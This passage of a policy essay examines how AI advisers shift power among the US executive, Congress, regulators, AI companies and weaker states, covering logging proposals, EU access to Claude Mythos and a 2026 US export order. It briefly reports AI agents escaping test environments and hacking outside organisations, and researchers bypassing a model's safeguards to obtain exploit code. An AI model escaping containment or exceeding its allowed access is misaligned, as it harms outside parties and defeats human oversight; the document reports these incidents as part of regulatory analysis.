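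The proposal would also leave most strategic advice unrestricted, because it limits what the executive can do to people with AI, not how well the executive plans. A president could still use the best available model to predict senators' votes, time a confrontation or find an overlooked procedural rule, none of which is on O'Keefe's list. Extending the ban to planning would be difficult, since Congress would have to distinguish a strategic adviser from the chatbot an official uses to improve a memo.

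### Logs and audits

Logging could cover advisers that aren't subject to any approval rule. In its policy ideas for government AI, Forethought proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and that the law treat these logs as federal records. Automated systems would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a court that handles secret surveillance cases. Forethought also wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security and whistleblowers in that field to be free to talk to Congress.

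AI could make some parts of government easier to inspect. A human adviser can give advice in person without leaving a record, but an AI system automatically produces one that another AI system can search. If a minister asked for ways to avoid a parliamentary vote, the question would be in the log. The minister might therefore ask a human instead, or use a private account.

Someone independent also needs to read the logs. In the same month that it published Tucker (2026), *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Government Executive reported that agencies had refused to give a watchdog information about the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project. An agency that refuses to hand over its staffing records will probably not volunteer its AI logs. Automatically sending copies to an outside body would work better than requesting them, though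 the executive would object that this exposes confidential advice and creates a target for spies.

Forethought also recommends that the legislature and the courts use AI more, with support from training, purpose-built tools, technical fellowships and a revived Office of Technology Assessment. Judges need this because they may have to decide whether an automated investigation was lawful. Forethought acknowledges that the rules it proposes could slow the government's adoption of AI, and it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

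### Whether Congress can catch up

AI might improve legislators' ability to read, draft and audit faster than it improves executives' ability to evade them. Reading a long bill with AI is already cheap. In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft AI law of nearly 270 pages. If each page takes about 700 tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 can read the whole draft for about $1.50. Even in an office with no AI specialist, an aide could ask the model before a vote to find every clause that gives the executive new discretion, then check the results by hand.

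Auditing could improve even more. If AI lets committee staff search every record they receive, an agency could no longer hide an embarrassing memo among 100,000 others. Suppose, for illustration, that agencies hand over a fifth of the records relevant to an inquiry and staff have time to read a tenth of those. They then see 2% of the relevant records. With AI, they could search the full 20%, and agencies would have to cut their disclosures by nine-tenths to cancel the gain.

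However, AI does not reveal the other 80%. Once a committee can search everything it receives, a better model helps only a little, and almost all further progress has to come from agencies disclosing more. Agencies would have more reason to withhold documents, classify them or avoid writing things down. In the case of the secret framework, for example, Congress has lacked access to the document, not time to read it. An adviser could guess at its contents from public statements, but a guess is a weak basis for accusing an agency of breaking its own rules.

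Faster drafting probably helps legislators less than faster reading does. Forethought notes that Congress passes fewer bills each year, but the decline isn't due to a shortage of drafted bills. A bill needs votes, floor time and usually the president's signature. An AI adviser might help legislators find a compromise that wins those votes, but it can also help the executive find an order that doesn't require a vote.

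AI is likely to help Congress most on subjects with plenty of public information, such as budgets, benefits and environmental rules. In intelligence, policing and military affairs, where an abuse of power would do the most damage, the executive will probably keep or increase its advantage because it controls the evidence and can act first.

### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January, while Trump remains president. Before the vote, Forethought pointed out that a Congress led by the president's opponents has more incentive to oversee the executive. In October, two Democratic senators, still in the minority, wrote to officials to ask about industry's influence on the secret AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Once they have a majority, Democrats can hold hearings and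 issue subpoenas.

Some Republicans also want a larger role for Congress. In September, Senator Todd Young pressed the White House for more oversight of AI, warning of attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). That month, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

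Trump can veto a stand-alone bill, so the new majority may do best by adding provisions to bills that the government can't do without. Forethought points to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which could include rules on logging or audits. Congress could also offer money for the new centre that is to coordinate work on software weaknesses, on condition that congressional committees see the framework. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the centre for 2027.

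Legislators have a much stronger incentive to investigate this president than to build lasting expertise. A hearing can produce headlines within a week, whereas CAIRO would take years to build and might then embarrass a Democratic president. Kosar says that Congress can fund its support agencies as much as it likes, but that few politicians will argue for more funding because voters think Congress is already overstaffed. Neither party knows who will control the executive from January 2029, so both might accept an approval requirement that began then.

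## AI companies and their regulators

Congress and the White House both depend on AI companies for their AI advisers. A body that regulates those companies faces opponents who build the advisers. A leading company can use stronger models before anyone else, spend more inference compute on a question, and draw on much better knowledge of its own systems than the regulator has.

Suppose a regulator asks whether a company's new model broke into another firm's computers during a test. The company's lawyers could prepare their reply with a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. They could also run it far more often than the regulator could run its own AI adviser, because the company pays only for the computing while the regulator pays the customer price. The company's adviser could search the test logs and the engineers' messages, while the regulator's would have only the documents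 the company sent.

That knowledge is probably the companies' biggest advantage over their regulators. Extra inference soon brings diminishing returns, and a lead of a few months only modestly improves the odds in most contests. In the forecasting tests, however, a system that couldn't search for information did far worse. Regulators of banks and medicines also know less than the firms they supervise, but AI development is unusually easy to hide. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading companies to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be hard, it said, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026).

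Outside experts can't easily check AI companies' claims for the regulator. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) points out that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their most advanced models. Groups that borrow computing from these companies depend on the firms they are evaluating.

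### How a new model reaches staff and customers

OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 2026. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* gives an idea of who makes such decisions. Under that version, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the process, in which no public body had a vote.

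The framework also required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring would add 20% to the computing needed during development, and that outside users would wait longer for new models. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. It noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could therefore drop those practices without breaking the law.

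Anthropic slowed its work on frontier models at several points in late 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz adds that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research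 on making future models more capable.

These delays lengthen the access lag only if the company's staff can use the model while customers wait. Suppose staff start using a model on the day it is finished, and customers get it 60 days later. If the company holds back the release for another 90 days to improve its filters, the lag grows from 60 days to 150. Under the earlier contest formula with r = 1, and assuming advice doubles in quality every six months, the company's chance of beating an equally well-staffed regulator rises from 56% to 64%. If the company instead delays both staff use and release by 90 days, the lag stays at 60 days. Postponing the training also leaves the lag unchanged, but it reduces the company's lead over rivals.

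Anthropic's pause on general release therefore widens the lag, even if the reason for it is good, while the limits on staff use narrow the lag a little. The 14-day wait makes almost no difference to a regulator because it covers only research on improving capabilities. It wouldn't stop an Anthropic lawyer or lobbyist from using a new model on the first day.

A regulator can also buy from another AI company. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so while one holds back a model, another will often sell something comparable. The regulator loses this option if they all pause releases together. A joint pause on training would be safer in this respect, because the companies' own staff would have to wait for new models too.

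Johnson reports that Anthropic now gives the evaluators METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", which lets them see its unreleased models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include such embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Evaluators inside the company could greatly reduce its advantage in knowledge. But these are private organisations working under a voluntary arrangement, and they help a regulator only if they can tell it what they find.

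### Brussels and Claude Mythos

The European Union spent months trying to get access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, mainly American companies, in April 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, led the effort. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by May 11, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. Anthropic had also missed a European Parliament hearing after being invited at short notice.

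Anthropic may not have been entirely free to agree. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested another explanation, that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas the UK's AI Security Institute has a proven record of testing models. On his account, technical skill and discretion did more to win a company's cooperation than the prospect of legal authority.

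OpenAI was more forthcoming than Anthropic. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model with strong hacking skills. The offer extended to European businesses and national governments, and included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Competition helped the Commission, since OpenAI could present itself as more cooperative than Anthropic, which was under pressure.

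In June, Anthropic promised ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The temporary US ban on foreign users followed. On July 1 the Commission said that the invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners. Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to verified organisations on September 1, but ENISA wasn't among them, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

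It isn't clear how much the law helped ENISA get access to Mythos. The AI Office's enforcement powers had begun on August 2, and BDM presents the access as part of the AI Act's rules for the riskiest models. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said in May that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the powers began, and a company that expects a legal demand has a reason to agree before it comes. But ENISA is a different body from the AI Office, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, in a statement carried by The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

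Marciniak thinks private control over a technology threatens people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, the decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. The Commission was close to this situation in May. OpenAI's offer made Anthropic easier to replace, but the Commission had no way to appeal the refusal.

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, so the episode shows who controls access to a frontier model, but not whether that access gives any advantage in strategy. From June, a Commission official who wanted help with a negotiation could use Claude Fable 5, the public version, except while the US ban interrupted access. Even for cybersecurity, the lack of access to Mythos may have mattered less than the headlines suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament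 that companies were already successfully fixing their software with less sophisticated models.

### Vaintrob's adoption gap

A regulator with access to a good model still has to put it to use. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that the gap would probably widen.

Some of her reasons apply to any new technology. Agencies have few technical staff, old computer systems and complicated purchasing rules. An official who tries something new gets little reward if it works and may be blamed if it fails. AI is especially hard for agencies to adopt because it works best with well-organised data, and much government data is sensitive, scattered across incompatible systems or still on paper. Companies, meanwhile, have to adopt useful technology or lose business to those that do, and their profits and experience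 make the next round of adoption easier.

Her evidence covers early 2025. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and the difference was growing. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for civilian agencies, including most regulators.

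Vaintrob also argues that if AI improves faster than linearly, a fixed time lag becomes a growing gap in capability. In the contest formula, though, a fixed lag leaves the regulator's odds unchanged if quality doubles at a steady rate, because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' quality.

A regulator's odds get worse if AI progress speeds up. Suppose the regulator is always 18 months behind, perhaps because of the budget cycle. The company's system is then about 2.8 times as good as the regulator's if quality doubles every year, 8 times as good if it doubles every six months, and 64 times as good if it doubles every three months. At r = 1, the company's chance of winning is 74%, 89% and 98% respectively. These figures assume no limit to how useful better advice can be, so they are probably too high for most disputes. But they show why a delay that did little harm with earlier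 software could be much more serious with AI.

A constant ratio can also be a problem when the regulator has to check everything the company does. Suppose the company's AI agents make 1,000 important changes to its systems each week and the regulator's agents can examine about 350 of them. If both capacities double, the regulator still examines the same share, but the number of unchecked changes rises from about 650 to about 1,300 a week.

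Vaintrob thinks it is dangerous for government agencies to adopt AI in haste, as well as too slowly. An agency that adopts it gradually can train its staff, test the systems and build some of its own tools. One that waits for a crisis may skip the tests and accept whatever a supplier offers, when the systems are more powerful and there may be fewer suppliers to choose from. Whoever controls the installed systems could then influence what they do or see confidential data. This is a particular problem for a regulator of AI companies, because its supplier may be a firm it supervises.

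Vaintrob therefore recommends measures that serve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, improving data systems and making it easier to buy products that another agency has already vetted. She also wants emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow if it had to adopt AI quickly. Such a team would be very useful to a small regulator, which might need thirty engineers for two months but could never justify employing them all year.

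The growth in federal agencies' reported uses of AI suggests that some of Vaintrob's figures are now out of date. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and found that six in ten used AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). This is mostly individual use for background research, writing and brainstorming. Vaintrob is also concerned with deeper changes, such as a standards agency that can rapidly test new AI models, and a survey of daily use doesn't measure progress on those.

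The companies have made progress too. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees. Quartz reported that the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. People often misjudge their own productivity, so the real figure could be much lower. But even if it is half that, officials who use a chatbot for background research have probably not caught up with the companies. Vaintrob acknowledges that the gap might close if AI progress stalls, if adoption becomes a national priority, or if the government takes more direct control of AI development.

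### What AI contributes to lobbying

AI companies have quickly become substantial lobbyists. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on US federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000, according to Axios. Each total was a record for the company. The older technology companies still spent far more: $7.1 million at Meta, $4.4 million at Amazon and $2.9 million at Google. Anthropic lobbied on topics including government purchasing and acceptable-use policies, which were central to its dispute with the Pentagon.

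Few public documents show how much of this work AI does. Lobbying disclosures list spending and topics, but companies don't have to reveal which tool drafted a briefing or predicted a senator's vote. Vaintrob raises AI-assisted lobbying as one way companies might gain political power. Anthropic's staff use AI heavily, so its lawyers and policy staff probably use it too, but we can't infer from this that they win more often as a result. Claims that AI companies already out-strategise their regulators with unreleased models are conjecture.

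The spending figures suggest that a lack of analysis does not limit lobbying. At Anthropic's list prices, $1.6 million would buy more than 300 of the $4,800 scenario batches in the earlier example, which is more than a policy team could read in a quarter. A lobbyist also needs contacts, credibility and a legislator with time to listen, none of which an AI adviser directly supplies.

AI's influence on the officials themselves is better documented. In Penta's survey, 27% of respondents said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Vaintrob and Hadshar both warn that officials might unknowingly rely on biased systems. A company could gain more from a slight bias in the answers that thousands of officials read than from a better lobbying strategy. The survey shows that this opportunity exists, but it doesn't show that anyone has used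 it.

Companies also lobby for regulation. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory government testing of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he added that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. Such rules would strengthen regulators, but they may also benefit the company that proposes them, which can suggest standards it already meets. A regulator with little expertise would struggle to tell which details serve the company rather than the public.

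### Powers that no adviser confers

A company can't authorise its own products, however good its adviser is. A regulator may be able to make it hand over documents, test its models and stop it from selling them. These powers, like a legislature's veto, work even when the company has the better arguments.

The EU has some of the strongest regulatory powers over AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. On September 11, Regnier said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

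The Commission has begun to use its powers, starting with the mildest. In late August, it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It was also investigating two incidents from the summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. On November 24, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning the two companies, while civil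 society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

A formal request for information partly offsets the company's advantage in knowledge. The regulator can use a commercial model to read the replies, and it can compare answers from several developers, which no developer can do. If four companies describe how they isolate their tests and a fifth is vague, the regulator can ask the fifth for the same details.

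But the Commission's powers may be weakest over unreleased models, where the companies' lead is greatest. The AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption prevents the Commission from regulating the testing of unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also reported doubt about whether the law covers models that escape from tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can control a model once the company wants to sell it, but has much less authority while only the company's staff can use it. Better legal advice could also make a real difference in a dispute over the exemption's scope, at least until a court decides.

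The AI Office also needs people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). LaCasse cites an April report that officials in the office thought it lacked the staff and authority to handle a major crisis. A good AI adviser could help 36 people read far more evidence, but they would still have to decide which claims to test and defend those decisions against companies that know the systems better.

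Blocking a model also hurts its users, who may include the regulator. Marciniak notes that switching suppliers is expensive for an organisation that has adapted its data, procedures and staff skills to one of them. If the AI Office did most of its analysis with Claude and then ordered Claude withdrawn from the European market, it would lose its own adviser in the middle of the case. It could avoid this by using several companies' models, or by running an open-weight model on its own machines and accepting that this model would be a few months behind the leading ones.

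## Strong states and weak states

A government can also lose its AI adviser because of a decision in another country. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from public use worldwide for more than two weeks. Most governments host no leading AI company and have very little computing capacity, so they have to decide how far to rely on advisers that someone else can switch off. By this measure even France and Canada are fairly weak states, though they have far more money and experts than Samoa or Malawi.

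### Chips, cloud services and models

The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large computing clusters, about three-quarters of the capacity was in the US and 15% was in China. More than 190 other countries share the rest, and most have almost none. A data centre inside a country may also belong to a foreign company. The EU, for instance, relies on non-EU countries for 70% of its cloud computing.

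A state that hosts the leading companies can restrict access to chips, cloud services or models. American export law can require a licence for an advanced chip even when one foreign company sells it to another, but chip controls work slowly because a country that can't get a licence keeps the chips it already has. A cloud provider can close an account in a day, though a customer with copies of its data can move elsewhere. Restrictions on a closed model work fastest, because the company runs the model on its own servers and can turn it off for one customer or for everybody within hours.

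US law covers chips more clearly than it covers services delivered over the internet. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to address what many people see as a gap in the Commerce Department's powers. The bill would let the department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology.

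A supplier state could also let foreigners have a worse product. Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility of export versions of AI agents that are weaker than the domestic ones. Arms exporters have long done this. The Soviet Union, for example, sold its allies tanks with poorer armour than its own army's. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, show that a company can easily sell two versions of one model. Buyers soon notice when a model refuses to answer questions about hacking, but they might never notice that it plans slightly less well. In Anthropic's bargaining experiment, people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair. A foreign ministry could check for this by having its embassy in Washington give the domestic version the same problems and comparing the answers. Nobody has yet reported an export version that gives worse political advice.

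### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The government had already tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

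On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

Accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A Bloomberg report on the same letter, News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the bypass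 only verbally. Lutnick most likely named a danger but offered no evidence for it. The administration's explanation was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning.

Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. American customers lost Fable 5 too, so the order didn't at first give them an advantage over foreigners. Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere, and a foreign ministry that lost its newest adviser could still use the previous one. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that a few organisations, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use an earlier preview of Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency could not.

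Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the Commerce Department's use of the law unprecedented, and export lawyers doubted that the law applied. Export controls cover transfers of technology, whereas a user abroad only sends questions to a model that stays on the company's servers. But Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, so the legal doubts did not protect foreign users.

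Anthropic also disputed the danger. It found that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept very little from foreign spies. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted because the talks had made "significant progress", Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, and he was satisfied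 with the safeguards against diversion to other users. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. So for a few days, selected American organisations had a model that foreign governments couldn't get.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported his explanation that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to important new models, quick reports of misuse, and computing power for research. International partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

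Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it made Fable 5 favour American positions in a negotiation. But a foreign ministry cannot inspect the model to check, and Lutnick's wording gives the ministry reason to wonder.

### Reactions in Europe and Canada

Critics had long warned that the US had a "kill switch" for foreign users of its AI, and many European politicians took the withdrawal as proof. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, so few users can have come to depend on it. The politicians' main worry was what a similar order would do in a few years. Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier that month, according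 to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though his company would gain from a search for alternatives.

On June 3, the European Commission had presented a plan to reduce this dependence. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, as part of an estimated €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud computing, AI and software over a decade. It hasn't confirmed how it will finance this. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Tripling capacity in six years means growing by 20% a year. If capacity elsewhere grew by a hypothetical 40% a year, Europe's capacity relative to everyone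 else's would fall by 60% over those six years.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the American systems. She would rather see smaller, more efficient models, and asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost. For forecasting she may well be right, because models a few months old do nearly as well as new ones. Her argument is weaker for hacking and programming, where models are improving much faster.

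On July 14, the European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic about US control over its models. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but Anthropic sent a member of its technical staff, Donny Greenberg. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member, thought the transatlantic partnership was perhaps "not as solid as we always expected". Another Dutch member, Kim van Sparrentak, asked what Anthropic was doing to stop anyone from weaponising the model for geopolitical gain. She later told Politico that the company "doesn't care about Europe".

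Greenberg replied that Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a framework that gave customers and governments more predictability. He could hardly have promised more, because Anthropic is an American company and no assurance it gives in Brussels would let it ignore an order from the US government. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU's AI Office, told the hearing that a new European cybersecurity plan would help organise access to such models and the choice of trusted users. She called this a matter of "technological sovereignty and security" as well as competition.

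The US may have lost some influence because of the order. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. In their August letter to the administration, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models, many of which are cheap and easy to deploy. They noted that one Chinese AI lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order. Investors evidently expected customers to switch, but the senators did not name any government that had.

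### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative for a state that doesn't trust American suppliers or can't afford them. The US government can't switch off a copy already running in Nairobi. But the state would still depend on Chinese developers for new versions, and those developers have relied partly on American chips in data centres outside China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had already acted against direct sales. In May, it issued guidance that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence, even if the company receiving them is in another country (BIS 2026). A Chinese developer could still rent time on chips owned by others, but a new rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this too.

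Under the rule, anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands or more. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

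Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule would have this effect only if the department refused most licences and Moonshot found no other source of chips.

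Longer gaps between releases would leave users of the models further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot released its weights. If every new version started 64 days behind and fell further behind until the next one appeared, a state that relied on Moonshot would be about five months behind on average with six-monthly releases and eight months behind with yearly ones. If the quality of advice doubles every six months, an equally well-staffed rival with the newest closed model would win 64% of contests at r = 1 with six-monthly releases and 72% with yearly ones. If strategy improves only as fast as forecasting has, the extra three months would hardly matter. Other developers also publish open-weight models, which would shorten the wait, but a shortage of computing power could make each Chinese release worse as well as later.

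The rule also affects other countries' own computing capacity. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the US. A qualifying American company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. The department cites the risk that someone will divert the chips to China, but the exemption also gives these countries another reason to rent computing capacity from American suppliers.

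### AI tools for small delegations

Small delegations struggle to cover large conferences. If a climate summit holds 12 sessions at once, a country with four negotiators can attend only a third of them. An AI adviser can't attend the others, but it could compare every new draft with the previous one and tell the negotiators overnight which changes affect their country.

Developers have built simple tools for this kind of work. In 2018, IBM presented the Cognitive Trade Advisor, a prototype it had developed for a project led by the Brazilian branch of the International Chamber of Commerce. It helped trade negotiators analyse rules of origin, which determine the country a product counts as coming from. At the 2025 UN climate conference, smaller delegations could use the NegotiateCOP app to work through hundreds of official documents. Both tools mainly help people find and understand texts,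 a much more limited task than simulating what a rival will accept.

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI adviser changed the outcome of a trade, climate or treaty negotiation. A delegation may well be better prepared and still get the same treaty. The effect would be difficult to measure, because nearly 200 countries negotiate over one text and the delegations that try a new tool may already be the best organised. Researchers could offer the tool to a random half of the small delegations that want it and count how many of their proposed amendments survive into the final text.

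### Scarce experts and foreign suppliers

The argument that weak states gain most starts from how few experts they have. Suppose a large state has a strength of ten in the earlier contest formula and a small state has one. The small state then wins 9% of the time. If an adviser works like extra staff and adds two units to each side's strength, the small state's chance more than doubles, to 20%. In the earlier example, the committee's chance rose only from 40% to 44%.

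Small states also have some of the authority they would need to act on an AI adviser's advice. The World Trade Organization and the UN climate talks normally decide by consensus, so any country can object. In practice, a small state rarely blocks a text that everyone else wants, partly because it may not know until too late which clause will hurt it. A cheap AI adviser could identify harmful clauses in time for the state to object.

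As with the committee, though, the gain can disappear if the large state buys far more advice or if advisers only multiply the work of existing experts. A small state could also do worse with an AI adviser, as struggling businesses did with an AI mentor in the Kenyan experiment. A ministry with one trade lawyer may be unable to tell good advice from bad.

A state that gets its AI adviser from a foreign supplier also risks exposing its plans. Intelligence agencies spied on small states' negotiators long before language models existed. According to a former Australian intelligence officer known as Witness K, Australia bugged Timor-Leste's cabinet office in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas in the sea between them. The agents reportedly used an aid project to renovate the building as cover. A free AI adviser from a powerful neighbour could offer a similar opening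 for spying, and a more direct one than a microphone, because negotiators would type their fallback positions into it.

Ordinary commercial services carry some of the same risk. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This is sensible for security, but it keeps a foreign ministry's questions on record for a month. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities with a valid legal order can make American companies hand over data, even from servers abroad. None of this shows that the US government has read any government's conversations with an AI adviser. Chinese services would raise similar fears, and the five senators list espionage and censorship among them.

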